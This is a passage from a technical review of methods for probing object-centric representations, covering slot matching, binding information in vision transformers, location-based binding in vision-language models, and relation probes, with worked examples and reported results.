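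However, the comparison gives slots an advantage, because only the head for a flat vector has numbered outputs and therefore the responsibility problem. Dittadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of representation are difficult to compare on this task.

The study also tested the models on pictures unlike those in training. In one set of tests, a single object had an unfamiliar colour, shape or texture (the researchers repainted it in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*). Predictions for the other objects hardly changed, but those for the altered object were often much worse, even though the researchers did not score the altered attribute. Retraining the head on altered pictures did not clearly improve the predictions, so the slot itself had probably lost the information.

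Other tests changed the whole scene. Showing more objects than in training, or covering part of the picture with a grey square, had little effect on how well the models separated the objects, but cropping and enlarging the picture often had a large effect. Attribute predictions generally got worse, and retraining the head reversed only a little of the decline.

An unfamiliar object causes a problem for loss matching, because the head can't output a colour that was absent from its training data. Dittadi and colleagues therefore paired slots with objects in two steps. They first matched all the objects using only the unaffected attributes, and kept only the pair containing the unfamiliar object. They then matched the remaining slots and objects using every attribute.

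In all four datasets, models with a higher adjusted Rand index also gave better attribute predictions. But all the pictures were synthetic, and the objects' attributes were independent of each other.

### Split, merged and empty slots

Each kind of slot failure affects the scores differently. The table compares the adjusted Rand index with mean covering. Mean covering finds the slot mask that best overlaps each true object, divides the area they share by the area they cover together, and averages over the objects. The values are for four objects of 100 pixels each, with no other errors.

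| Failure | Adjusted Rand index | Mean covering |
|---|---|---|
| One object split evenly over two slots | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Two objects in one slot | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| One extra slot with only background | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every object's slot also covers 300 background pixels | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Two slots swap objects halfway through a video (scored over the whole video) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

**Split objects.** The adjusted Rand index penalises splitting an object across slots under the formula that Dittadi and colleagues give, although they write that it does not. A probe's score may not reflect the split. The one-to-one pairing uses only one of the two slots, and if that slot contains the object's colour and class, the record is correct. The other slot is left over, and the 2022 study did not penalise leftover slots. If each record also includes a number that marks it as real or empty, as in the work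 of Locatello and colleagues, the second copy becomes a false alarm. Whether a split is a fault depends on what counts as an object. SOLD used three slots for different parts of its robot, which is wrong if the answer key lists one robot but reasonable if it lists the gripper separately.

If a model merges two objects into one slot, a probe that outputs one record per slot can describe only one of them. In a scene with four objects, it therefore gets at most three right, unless a spare slot happens to supply the fourth record. The merged slot may still contain both descriptions. To test this, one could train a probe that outputs two records per slot and see whether it recovers the missing object.

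**Empty slots** are normal when a model has more slots than the scene has objects, so the probe must learn to recognise them. World models have the same problem. *SCOUT* (2026) predicts how far each object will move after an action, and it is also trained to predict no movement for slots that match no real object.

**Background.** Slot Attention often spreads a plain background over all its slots. For this reason, it had a high adjusted Rand index but much lower covering on three datasets in the 2022 study. Dittadi and colleagues expected this spreading to have little effect on attribute predictions, which followed the Rand index rather than the covering. An experimenter should therefore look at a model's masks before counting low covering against it. Nishimoto and Matsubara avoid the problem by giving their model a separate learned vector for everything that stays the same, which leaves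 the slots free for objects.

### Scoring location and content together

Separate averages for masks and attributes can hide whether a model got both right for the same object. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) describes two faults that such scores miss. A model may describe an object correctly but locate it badly, and still get the same content score as a model that locates it well. A model may also spread one object over several slots, or the answer to a question may come from the wrong slot.

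Their joint measure, attribution-aware grounded accuracy, uses questions about photographs and the outlines of the objects needed to answer them. It works as follows:

1. A small network converts the slots into inputs for a language model, which answers the question.
2. For each slot, compute how strongly the output would respond to a small change in that slot.
3. Select the K slots with the strongest response, where K is the number of objects the question requires.
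4. Combine their masks and compute the overlap with the true outlines. The question scores this overlap if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong.

An older measure, grounded accuracy, also multiplies correctness by overlap, but does not check which slots influenced the answer. These are the results for four of the eight models, in per cent, with the language model Phi-2. Singh and colleagues built mFRESA themselves:

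| Model | Mask overlap | Answers right | Grounded accuracy | Joint measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2 | 47.99 | 66.27 | 32.40 | 11.92 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 59.09 | 61.05 | 33.94 | 13.25 |
| SPOT | 53.76 | 64.08 | 38.45 | 12.81 |
| mFRESA | 56.92 | 67.58 | 39.20 | 13.91 |

FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks of all eight models but answered fewer questions correctly than DINOSAURv2. Singh and colleagues suggest that it lost useful information when its developers retrained its image features on a fairly small dataset. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between mask overlap and correct answers was 0.35 with Phi-2 and 0.50 with a larger language model. This link is much weaker than the one Dittadi and colleagues found, perhaps because photographs are harder than synthetic scenes and the questions require more than single attributes, but eight models are too few to settle the matter.

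The joint scores are all low, but this doesn't prove that the answers came from the wrong slots. How a network responds to a small change is only a rough guide to what it relies on, and a different way of computing each slot's influence lowered mFRESA's score from 13.91 to 9.48. The ranking of six models stayed broadly similar (a correlation of 0.77), so the measure is better for comparing models than for judging one alone. A language model is also a powerful probe that can guess many answers. On a standard set of such questions, Phi-2 answered 38.2% correctly when random noise replaced the slots and 53.9% with mFRESA's slots.

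A probe with one shared head can use the same idea without estimating influence, because each record comes from a known slot. If the record is right, the object's score can be the overlap between the object and that slot's mask. If the record is wrong, the score is zero. In the earlier example, where the cube's description was in the ball's slot and the ball's was in the cube's, both objects score zero even with loss matching.

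### Slots that swap objects

In a video, a slot may hold the cube in one frame and the ball in the next. A probe that pairs slots with objects anew in every frame doesn't detect this. Suppose a ten-frame video shows the running example's four objects, and the slots of the cube and the ball swap contents after the fifth frame. With new pairings in each frame, all 40 records are right. If the experimenter keeps the pairing from the first frame, the records for the cube and the ball are wrong in the last five frames, which leaves 30 right. The difference between the two scores measures how consistently each slot holds the same object. If two red balls swap slots, the swap can be detected only from their positions.

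Pairing slots with objects in the first frame is risky if an object is hidden in that frame. It is safer to choose the single pairing with the lowest total matching error over the whole video.

Designers of world models make the same choice. Spieler and colleagues pair predicted slots with goal slots anew at every step, because their model doesn't guarantee a stable order. Nishimoto and Matsubara also reorder the slots before computing the prediction loss. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, use an encoder called SlotContrast, whose training rewards slots that stay similar from frame to frame. They can therefore compare slot k with slot k directly:

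fixed identity: J = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − gₖ‖²

matched anew: J = min over π of (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − g_π(k)‖²

Here ẑₖ is a predicted slot, gₖ is a slot of the goal picture, and π is a pairing. The second value is never higher than the first. If the model swaps two objects during its prediction, the swap raises only the first value.

Nazirjonov and colleagues tested whether stable, well-separated slots help an agent plan. They saved the SlotContrast encoder at several points in its training and built a world model on each version. On the block-pushing task Push-T, planning success rose with the adjusted Rand index (r = 0.96), which they computed over whole videos so that it falls when slots swap objects. The gains levelled off once the slots were good. Other properties of the encoder may also have improved during training, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the slots.

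In the same study, an older encoder, VideoSAUR, split single objects across slots and mixed them with the background. It reached 74.7% success, compared with 84.7% for SlotContrast. But VideoSAUR reached 85.3% when the model also received the agent's state as a separate input and had to predict hidden slots during training. An agent's success is therefore weak evidence that its slots separate objects well.

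In a second task, with a robot arm and a small cube, the slot scores were high from the start because the arm covers most of the object pixels. The cube mattered for the task but barely affected the score. A probing study should report results for each object separately, or at least give small objects the same weight as large ones.

### Good object latents and poor control

Conversely, object vectors can look good by the usual measures but support worse control. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built DLPWM, a world model whose state is a set of "particles". Each particle has separate numbers for an object's position, depth, size, transparency and appearance, which should make it easy to probe.

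On tasks in which a robot arm lifts an object, DLPWM's reconstructed pictures differed less from the originals than DreamerV3's did (0.038 against 0.050 on a measure of visual difference, for lifting a cube). Its predictions over 15 steps were about as good as DreamerV3's, including for combinations of shape and colour absent from training. But agents trained on DLPWM's particles did worse than those trained with DreamerV3, because they learned to reach the cube but had trouble grasping and lifting it.

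To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined the particles around 39 moments of contact between the arm and an object, in ten episodes. An object's position, size and appearance should not change before anything touches it. In DLPWM, the particles' values for all three began to shift up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was only close to the object. The researchers suggest that these shifts, along with occasional swaps of identity, gave the agent unreliable inputs when it needed precise ones.

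This explanation fits the timing but remains a hypothesis. They proposed smoothing each particle over time but did not test whether this improves control, and they trained each model with only two random seeds. SOLD's results are partly similar. When the target was always red, DreamerV3 did better than SOLD on the tasks that involve contact, pushing (97.1% against 82.8%) and lifting (96.7% against 85.8%). But SOLD did better on both when it had to find the odd one out.

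Such a fault could easily leave a probe's average score almost unchanged, because contact takes up few frames. One can plot the probe's error by the number of frames before and after contact, and compare it with the error when the arm is far away. The test videos must also contain the events that matter. Mosbach and colleagues first trained SOLD's encoder on random movements, which rarely lift a block. When they kept that encoder frozen, lifted blocks dissolved in its reconstructions. Further training on the agent's own experience fixed this, but testing a probe only on random movements would not have revealed the problem.

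## Telling bound objects from a bag of attributes

One picture shows a red cube and a blue ball, and another shows a red ball and a blue cube. Separate probes for red, blue, cube and ball can score perfectly on both pictures without distinguishing them, because all four attributes are present in both. The missing binding information is whether the cube is red, which amounts to one bit if the two pictures are equally common.

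A network loses this bit if it represents a picture by adding up one vector per attribute. Both pictures then get the same sum, red + blue + cube + ball, so no probe can tell them apart. Such a representation is called a bag of attributes. The network keeps the bit only if it represents a red cube as something more than the sum of red and cube, or records which attributes occur at the same place.

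The swapped-pair test, which Michalkiewicz and colleagues used on their foveated probes, directly checks whether a probe can tell which attributes belong to which object. The two pictures in a pair contain the same attributes in different combinations, such as a red cube and a blue sphere in one and a blue cube and a red sphere in the other. A probe gets credit only if it is right about both pictures. A probe for red cubes that relies on the attributes alone gives the same answer for both, so it gets half of the pictures right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

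Some versions of the test use captions. In one, described in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), CLIP must decide whether a picture shows an orange square and a blue triangle or an orange triangle and a blue square. CLIP picks the caption whose vector is more similar to the picture's vector, and it often pairs the colours with the wrong shapes. As the title indicates, CLIP behaves like a bag-of-words model when it compares pictures with text, but not within either alone. Failing a caption test is therefore weak evidence that the picture's vector has lost the binding.

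### Binding information

Huang and colleagues measure binding in bits, using their feature code F (which attributes occur) and object code O (which combinations occur). Let Z be the network's activations. The entropy H(O) is the average number of bits needed to specify the object code, and H(O | Z) is the number still needed by someone who knows the activations. The binding information is the difference:

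I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

This quantity also gives credit for knowing the attributes. Suppose half of the pictures show a cube and a ball in red and blue, and the other half show them in green and yellow, with either shape equally likely to have either colour. There are four equally likely scenes, so H(O) is 2 bits. A bag of attributes reveals which two colours are present, which is worth 1 bit, so it scores 50% without any binding. Huang and colleagues therefore define a second version, which counts only what the activations add to the feature code:

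I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

The last step works because the object code determines the feature code. In the example, the bag of attributes now scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Dividing the first version by H(O) and the second by H(O | F) gives the share of the available information that the activations contain, which can be compared across datasets.

The measurement has five steps:

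1. Calculate H(O) and H(F) from the rules that generated the pictures.
2. Train one probe per combination of attributes. The probe for combination k receives the activations and the true answers for combinations 1 to k − 1, and predicts whether k is present.
3. Add up the probes' cross-entropy losses on test pictures, in bits. The total is an estimate of H(O | Z).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the attributes to estimate H(F | Z).
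5. Put the estimates into the formulas.

An imperfect probe has a higher loss than the true H(O | Z), so apart from sampling error, the estimate of I(O; Z) can only be too low. The conditional estimate can also be too high, because it subtracts the attribute information. If the attribute probe misses some of that information, the binding looks better than it is.

### The ColorShape experiment

Huang and colleagues applied this to DINOv2-Large, an image network, using pictures of coloured shapes. Each picture uses six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, and shows 18 of the 36 possible combinations at random positions without overlap. Every chosen colour and shape appears at least once. The test set has 131 selections of colours and shapes, so H(F) = 7.0 bits. Each selection allows 8,058,525,440 sets of 18 objects, which adds 32.9 bits, so H(O) = 39.9 bits.

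Because of these rules, each probe receives the earlier answers. For example, if 18 objects have already been found, all the remaining combinations must be absent. Withholding the earlier answers raised the loss of one kind of probe from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

| Probe | Input | Loss, object code (bits) | Share of binding information | Share beyond the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | summary token | 34.2 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
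| Quadratic | summary token | 22.0 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Four-layer network | summary token | 20.6 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Attention, quadratic readout | spatial tokens | 3.1 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token holds less than half of the binding information. This assumes that no other probe would recover much more, which is plausible because the four-layer network has about 46 times as many weights as the quadratic probe but recovered only 1.4 bits more.

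To treat all the summary-token probes alike, the researchers subtracted the attribute information that a quadratic probe had found, which gave the linear probe its 0.8%. If they had used the linear attribute probe, whose loss was 4.4 bits instead of 1.6, the share would have been 9.4%, which is still small.

The attention probe has one query per combination and a quadratic readout. When the object was present, the largest weight was almost always on one of its patches. The probe can probably bind attributes largely by location, because the objects don't overlap and a token on the red cube is likely to contain both "red" and "cube". No layer can add information that the pixels lack, so the 92.2% shows that the last layer keeps the binding information in a form a small probe can use.

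On photographs with labelled colours, the share beyond the attributes was between 41.8% and 46.4% for three networks, using the summary token together with the average of the spatial tokens. The entropy for photographs is approximate because the researchers had to assume that objects occur independently.

### Why products of features are needed

Suppose a network stores two numbers about each cube-and-ball picture. The number x is +1 if the left object is red and −1 if it is blue, and y is +1 if it is a cube and −1 if it is a ball.

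| Left object | Right object | x | y | xy | Red cube present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | blue ball | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| red ball | blue cube | +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| blue cube | red ball | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| blue ball | red cube | −1 | −1 | +1 | yes |

A linear probe computes w₁x + w₂y + b. Its scores for the two "yes" pictures add up to 2b, and so do its scores for the two "no" pictures, so it can't give both "yes" pictures a positive score and both "no" pictures a negative one. A quadratic probe can compute the product xy, which gives the right answer every time.

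A linear probe would succeed if the network had already calculated the product and stored it as a separate number. The linear probe's low score suggests that DINOv2-Large mostly does not store the product this way in its summary token.

Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe that shares weights between combinations of colour and shape. It scores a red cube as (U_red z) · (V_cube z) + b, using the same matrix U_red for every red object and the same V_cube for every cube. This probe had a sixth as many weights as the quadratic probe without sharing, but its loss was only 2.4 bits higher. Most of what the probe without sharing found therefore follows one rule for all combinations, which multiplies a colour part by a shape part.

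The feature code records whether red occurs but not how often, so the conditional measure wrongly counts knowing that a picture has five red objects as binding information. This could matter a great deal in ColorShape. Once the number of objects of each colour and shape is known, at most 297,200 of the 8 billion sets are possible (the maximum is reached when every chosen colour and shape appears three times). The counts therefore provide at least 14.7 bits, more than the 13.9 bits that the best probe found in the summary token beyond the attributes.

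So a summary token that stored only counts could in principle get the same score. But if it stored them linearly, the linear probe should have benefited, since a red cube is more likely in a picture with many red objects and many cubes. A quadratic probe might still extract counts that the token stores in another form. The spatial tokens must contain more than counts, because counts provide roughly 21 bits on average and the attention probe extracted 31.0.

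### Which patches belong to the same object

Another approach asks whether two image patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, call this property IsSameObject. They trained probes on pairs of patch tokens x and y from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects:

| Probe | Score for patches x and y |
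|---|---|
| Linear | w · x + w · y + b |
| Diagonal quadratic | Σᵢ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b |
| Full quadratic | (W₁x) · (W₂y) + b |
| Class or identity | Σ over c of p(c given x) × p(c given y) |

The rows of W₂ are those of W₁, some with their signs reversed, so that exchanging x and y doesn't change the score. The probe in the last row predicts which class or object each patch belongs to, then computes the probability that the two predictions agree.

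The linear probe can't compare patches. If two patches of object A score 2a and two patches of object B score 2c, a pair with one patch from each scores a + c, which is halfway between, so it never gets the lowest score. The full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. Its advantage over the diagonal probe suggests that the information is spread over many directions instead of a few coordinates.

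Always answering "different" is right for 72.6% of pairs. At each network's best layer, the quadratic probe was right for 90.2% with DINOv2-Large, 84.2% with a network trained on image labels, 82.9% with CLIP and 76.3% with MAE. It therefore made 64% fewer errors than the baseline with DINOv2-Large, but only 14% fewer with MAE. Because the networks have similar designs, Li and colleagues conclude that the ability comes from particular kinds of training.

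They also made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe increasingly separated the cars from one another, but in later layers it grouped all the red cars together. A study that probes only the last layer could therefore miss the distinction between two identical objects.

To test whether the network needs this information, Li and colleagues used the trained probe to extract a "binding" part from each token at layer 18 and shuffled these parts among the patches. A newly trained segmentation head then outlined individual objects less accurately (average overlap fell from 35.1% to 28.2%), and the network's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing each part with the average for the true object raised the overlap to 37.0%. Shuffling other information of the same size might also worsen performance,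 and they don't claim to have shown that binding causes the better performance.

### The signal fades with distance

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined what the overall accuracy hides. Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal measured the probability that the probe links two patches of the same object at distance d, and fitted a curve:

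P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

The length λ describes how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level at which it settles. With DINOv3, for objects of at least 64 patches, the probability fell from 0.74 for pairs less than three patches apart to 0.50 for pairs at least 22 patches apart. The curves for smaller objects were similar, so distance matters more than size. On COCO, λ was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3 and 7.6 for CLIP, and c was a little over 0.4 for both. For MAE, the probe was close to chance at every distance.

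The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points less accurate at separating patches of two objects when the objects belonged to the same class. The gap was about the same for pairs matched on distance. A simple measure of similarity between tokens had a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so resemblance alone doesn't explain the probe's gap. Singal suggests that the signal has two parts, a local one that fades with distance and a weaker one that groups objects by class.

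The training pairs may have caused part of the decline. Singal used equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs but doesn't mention matching the two groups by distance. Patches that are far apart usually belong to different objects, so a probe could learn to answer "different" for distant pairs when other evidence is weak. All three kinds of probe showed the decline, but they were trained on the same kind of pairs, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. A better test would match the distances in training and report, for each distance, how often the probe labels patches of different objects as the same object. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether a level of 0.4 reflects any binding.

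*I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) controlled the objects' appearance more strictly. Its pictures contain two identical blobs, so colour, shape and texture can't show which blob a patch belongs to. The probes did better on intact blobs than on versions with rotated or rearranged patches, which break the continuous outline. But accuracy on these altered versions was still far above the 50.1% baseline. Continuity therefore helps the networks group patches, but nearness and other cues contribute much of the score.

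### Grouping patches is not the same as binding attributes

If the cube and the ball stay in place and swap colours, the correct IsSameObject label for every pair of patches stays the same. The labels therefore don't specify which shape has which colour, and a perfect IsSameObject probe gives the same outputs for {red cube, blue ball} and {blue cube, red ball}.

Grouping can still be a step towards binding. If one patch shows a corner of the cube and another shows only red, knowing that both patches belong to the same object is enough to conclude that the cube is red. The tokens must also contain the colour and shape, and something has to combine them. Grouping isn't always necessary either, since a small object may fit into a single patch whose token has both attributes. Huang and colleagues, who include some of the IsSameObject researchers, criticise the probe for assuming that each patch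 shows one well-separated object. A study of binding should therefore report IsSameObject as a measure of grouping and use swapped pairs to test attribute binding.

### Location as the link between attributes

Models that take pictures and answer in text seem to use location to find which attributes belong together. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studied Qwen2-VL-7B with pictures of six objects and a caption that described five of them, leaving the model to describe the sixth. At the last word of the caption, the activations in layers 19 and 20 separated pictures by the location of the sixth object. Activations separated pictures by its colour and shape only in layers 23 to 27. The model apparently finds the object's location first, then uses it as an index to retrieve the attributes.

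To test this, the researchers edited the keys, the vectors that attention compares with a query. They took the difference between the keys at two locations and averaged it over many pictures, which removes most of what is specific to the objects. They then added this average difference to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other. When asked for the colour of the first object, the model gave the colour of the second, with success rates of 93% to 99% depending on the pair of locations. The edit worked in layers 21 to 28 but was much less effective in earlier layers.

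These indices were weaker when objects shared attributes. With 16 objects in a grid, the model identified the missing object 79% of the time when the objects had varied colours and shapes, but 59% of the time when they had only four colours and four shapes between them. Replacing the activation at the last word with the average activation for the same location in the more varied pictures raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, so weak indices explain about half of the drop in accuracy.

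*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar location vectors in the activations of object names in 11 models. Adding such vectors reversed the models' preference between "left" and "right" in about 64% of cases, compared with about 30% for random vectors of the same length.

The location information can lie outside the object's own tokens. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict from an object's tokens whether it was the left, middle or right one of three. The same probes gave consistent answers on background tokens in whole strips above and below each object. Swapping only the tokens on the left and right objects did not reliably change the model's answer, but swapping the whole strips did. The language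 part of the model could build its own indices on the object tokens, but these mattered mainly when the researchers removed the location information from the picture.

Cui and colleagues then strengthened the location signal in all the image tokens of ordinary photographs. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors, compared with 13.1% for random directions. A probe that reads only the tokens covering an object may therefore miss information that the model uses to bind it.

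### Interference between similar objects

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why shared attributes cause errors. A compositional code represents a green T partly like other green things and partly like other Ts, whereas a conjunctive code uses an unrelated vector for each combination. Compositional codes make new combinations easier to handle, but they also cause similar objects to interfere with one another.

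The researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in four colours and four shapes, and compared the similarities between its vectors with those expected from a compositional code and from a conjunctive code. The correlation was 0.93 for the compositional code and 0.63 for the conjunctive one. The 0.63 is not evidence of a partly conjunctive code, because a purely compositional code has the same correlation with the conjunctive pattern if objects that share one attribute have a similarity of one half.

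When the model searched for a target among many other letters, it attended mainly to letters that shared the target's colour or shape. Training it to name the coordinates of each object in turn reduced this attention to distractors. Models trained this way could also count more objects than they had seen in training, whereas models trained to answer directly fell to 0% accuracy on the larger counts. This fits the interference account, but listing the objects also gives the model more computation steps, so the improvement need not come from better binding alone.

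### Who did what

Swapped pairs also occur in language. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same words, so a bag of words leaves out which person fills which role. Probes that assemble whole propositions, covered in the next section, depend on this kind of binding.

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small, readable part of a model's activations contains information about which attributes belong to which object. They identified this part with the J-lens, a method that finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the direction in the activations that on average makes the model more likely to output that word. They described each activation using up to 16 of these directions. The result can be read as a list of words, so other researchers have proposed using it to monitor a model's internal reasoning before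 it answers.

The test sentences come in groups of four. In one group, the doctor is the one who treats or the one who receives treatment, and appears first or second in the sentence. This requires passive sentences such as "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", and it prevents a probe from using word order as a substitute for role. These are the accuracies of linear probes at the end of the sentence, where chance is 0.50:

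| Input to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Everything outside the readable part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Readable part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The random subspace is an essential control because reducing an activation of Qwen3.6-27B from 5,120 numbers to any 16 directions would lose most of the role information. The readable part does slightly worse than random directions, so it is not especially informative about roles. The comparison may slightly understate how informative it is, because the J-lens picks new words for each activation, while the random directions stay the same, which makes them easier for a linear probe to use.

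The scores near 0.98 come from tests on the same pairs of people as in training. On new pairs, such as driver and passenger after training on doctors, nurses, teachers and students, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance, to 0.28 for the full activations. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing set-up. At the person's own name, the full activations scored 0.59 to 0.64 on new pairs and the readable part scored 0.51 to 0.52. The probes therefore mostly learned to recognise specific people in a role, such as a doctor who is treating someone, and learned only a little about the role in general.

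Even when decodability was low, the readable part sometimes affected the model's answers. Removing the ten most active directions of that part at the person's name lowered Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about roles from 0.990 to 0.740, while its recall of other facts stayed high. Removing random directions did almost no damage. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles.

### Building a test set for binding

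In a test set for binding, the attributes alone should not help predict the answer. The steps below use the running example but also apply to roles in sentences.

1. **Swap attributes within pairs of scenes.** For each scene, make a copy in which two objects exchange one attribute and nothing else changes. Give credit only when the probe is right about both. Also vary where the objects are, as in the table with x and y, so that the probe can't learn that the left object is usually red.
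2. **Add objects that share attributes with the target.** A scene with a red cube should also contain a red ball and a blue cube. Michalkiewicz and colleagues do this with their lures in the foveated-probe experiment. It helps to have a second set with the same number of objects but few shared attributes, as in the grids of Assouel and colleagues, because the difference shows how much interference matters.
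3. **Hold out some combinations.** Train on red cubes, blue cubes and blue balls, and test on red balls. Haputhanthri and colleagues did this in their search task, with six combinations as training targets and ten others as test targets. A separate probe for each combination can't pass such a test, since the one for red balls has only ever seen the answer "absent". The probe needs shared weights for colours and shapes, like the one Huang and colleagues tried, or it must output the attributes of each object.
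4. **Match the attribute counts.** Scenes with and without a red cube should have the same number of red objects and the same number of cubes. In ColorShape, one could use every chosen colour and shape exactly three times. This would leave up to 297,200 arrangements per selection, or 18.2 bits that counts can't explain.

Before probing a network, it helps to train the same probe on the true attribute counts alone. If this count-only probe gets any swapped pairs right, the test set has a leak.

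## Decoding relations between pairs of objects

A relation probe takes the vectors of two objects, a subject u and an object v, and returns a relation such as "behind" or the label "no relation". Running it on every ordered pair of objects gives the edges of the scene graph.

### Combining two vectors

The probe computes one score per relation. The table shows the usual forms and their weight counts for vectors of 1,024 numbers, excluding constant terms.

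| Probe | Score for u and v | Weights for one relation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map on the joined vectors | a · u + c · v + b | 2,048 |
| Bilinear | uᵀWv + b | 1,048,576 |
| Bilinear, rank 16 | (Pu) · (Qv) + b | 32,768 |
| Network with 100 hidden units | w · g(Pu + Qv + p) + b | 204,900, mostly shared between relations |

A linear map is enough to decode whether object A is left of object B. A is left of B when x_B − x_A is positive, where x is horizontal position. If each object's vector contains its x, the probe can compute this difference as a weighted sum with weights −1 and 1. The probe does the subtraction itself, so its success shows that the vectors contain positions but not that the network compared them.

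No linear probe on the colours of two objects can decode whether they are the same colour, just as none could decode IsSameObject for patches. The average score of the red–blue and blue–red pairs equals the average score of the red–red and blue–blue pairs, so the probe classifies at most three of the four pairs correctly. Linear probes fail on "next to" for the same reason, as the same argument shows with two distant positions in place of the two colours.

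A bilinear form can test whether two objects have the same colour because it multiplies entries of their vectors, u and v. If the vectors store red as (1, 0, 0), blue as (0, 1, 0) and green as (0, 0, 1), u · v is 1 for equal colours and 0 otherwise. A small network can do the same test with one hidden unit per colour, which is active only when both objects have that colour. A purely bilinear form can't compute the difference x_B − x_A unless the vectors contain a constant, which can be added by appending a 1 to each vector.

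A linear probe can detect whether two objects are the same if the network has already compared them. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained image transformers on pictures with two pairs of coloured shapes. The network had to judge whether both pairs contained identical shapes or both contained different ones, as opposed to one of each. In a network fine-tuned from CLIP, attention within single objects peaked at layer 3, attention between the two members of a pair at layer 5, and attention between the pairs later still. A linear probe for whether the shapes in a pair were identical also reached its maximum accuracy at about layer 5.

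Adding the probe's "different" direction to the representation of an identical pair at layer 5 reliably made the network treat the pair as different. This stopped working in deeper layers, although the probe stayed accurate. A network that started from DINOv2 behaved similarly, but those with other pretraining did not. Networks without pretraining stayed at chance (50.1%) until Lepori and colleagues added two training losses, one that separates colour from shape and one that encourages attention to move from objects to pairs. Accuracy reached 94.1% with both losses, but at most 54.4% with either alone. All these networks were trained on the task itself, so the experiment shows that transformers can learn an explicit comparison, but not that a pretrained network makes one when its training doesn't require it.

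Larger probes bring back the problem of memorisation. Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that pick each word's grammatical parent in a sentence. Their control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary to attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word, and keeps that assignment in every sentence. A bilinear probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, while a network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%. Dropout raised the bilinear probe's score on the real task to 90.4% and lowered its score on the control to 73.7%.

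The split between training and test data matters for the same reason. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and colleagues on whether a probe can tell that one word names a broader category than another, as "animal" does for "dog". The probe's accuracy was above 0.90 when only the category word was new to it, but below 0.60 when both words were new. For images, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) keeps the two pictures in each of its 355 matched pairs on the same side of the split.

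### Direction, overlap and imbalance

In the running example, D is behind A, so behind(D,A) is true and behind(A,D) is false. A probe that detects only that one of the two is behind the other would give the same answer for both orders. The test set should therefore include both orders, and a probe should get credit only if it is right about both.

Any matrix W is the sum of a symmetric part, (W + Wᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (W − Wᵀ)/2. Exchanging u and v leaves the symmetric part's score unchanged and reverses the sign of the antisymmetric part's score. A probe for "same colour" needs only the symmetric part, and forcing W to be symmetric roughly halves the number of free weights. A probe for "behind" needs the antisymmetric part to distinguish "u is behind v" from "v is behind u".

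The transpose Wᵀ gives the inverse relation, so a matrix for "behind" also provides one for "in front of". *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) connects this to the reversal curse, in which a language model learns a fact in one direction and can't recall it in the other. In a model that didn't show the curse on invented family facts, a bilinear probe's precision rose sharply in layers 6 to 9. The baseline, a guess that ignores the subject, is right a third of the time because each family has three husbands.

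Cao and colleagues also used one matrix per relation. They studied six relations between word meanings and found that asymmetric ones, such as "is a kind of", were more clearly represented than symmetric ones, such as "is the opposite of". They point out that testing whether a probe has learned a chain rule (if A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, then A is a kind of C) requires keeping all indirect pairs, such as A and C, out of the training data.

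Several relations can hold for one pair, as when D is both behind A and left of it. Softmax probabilities sum to one across the relations, so softmax suits only targets with one label per pair. If a pair can have several labels, each relation needs its own yes/no output, trained with binary cross-entropy, as in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025). "No relation" then means that every output is "no".

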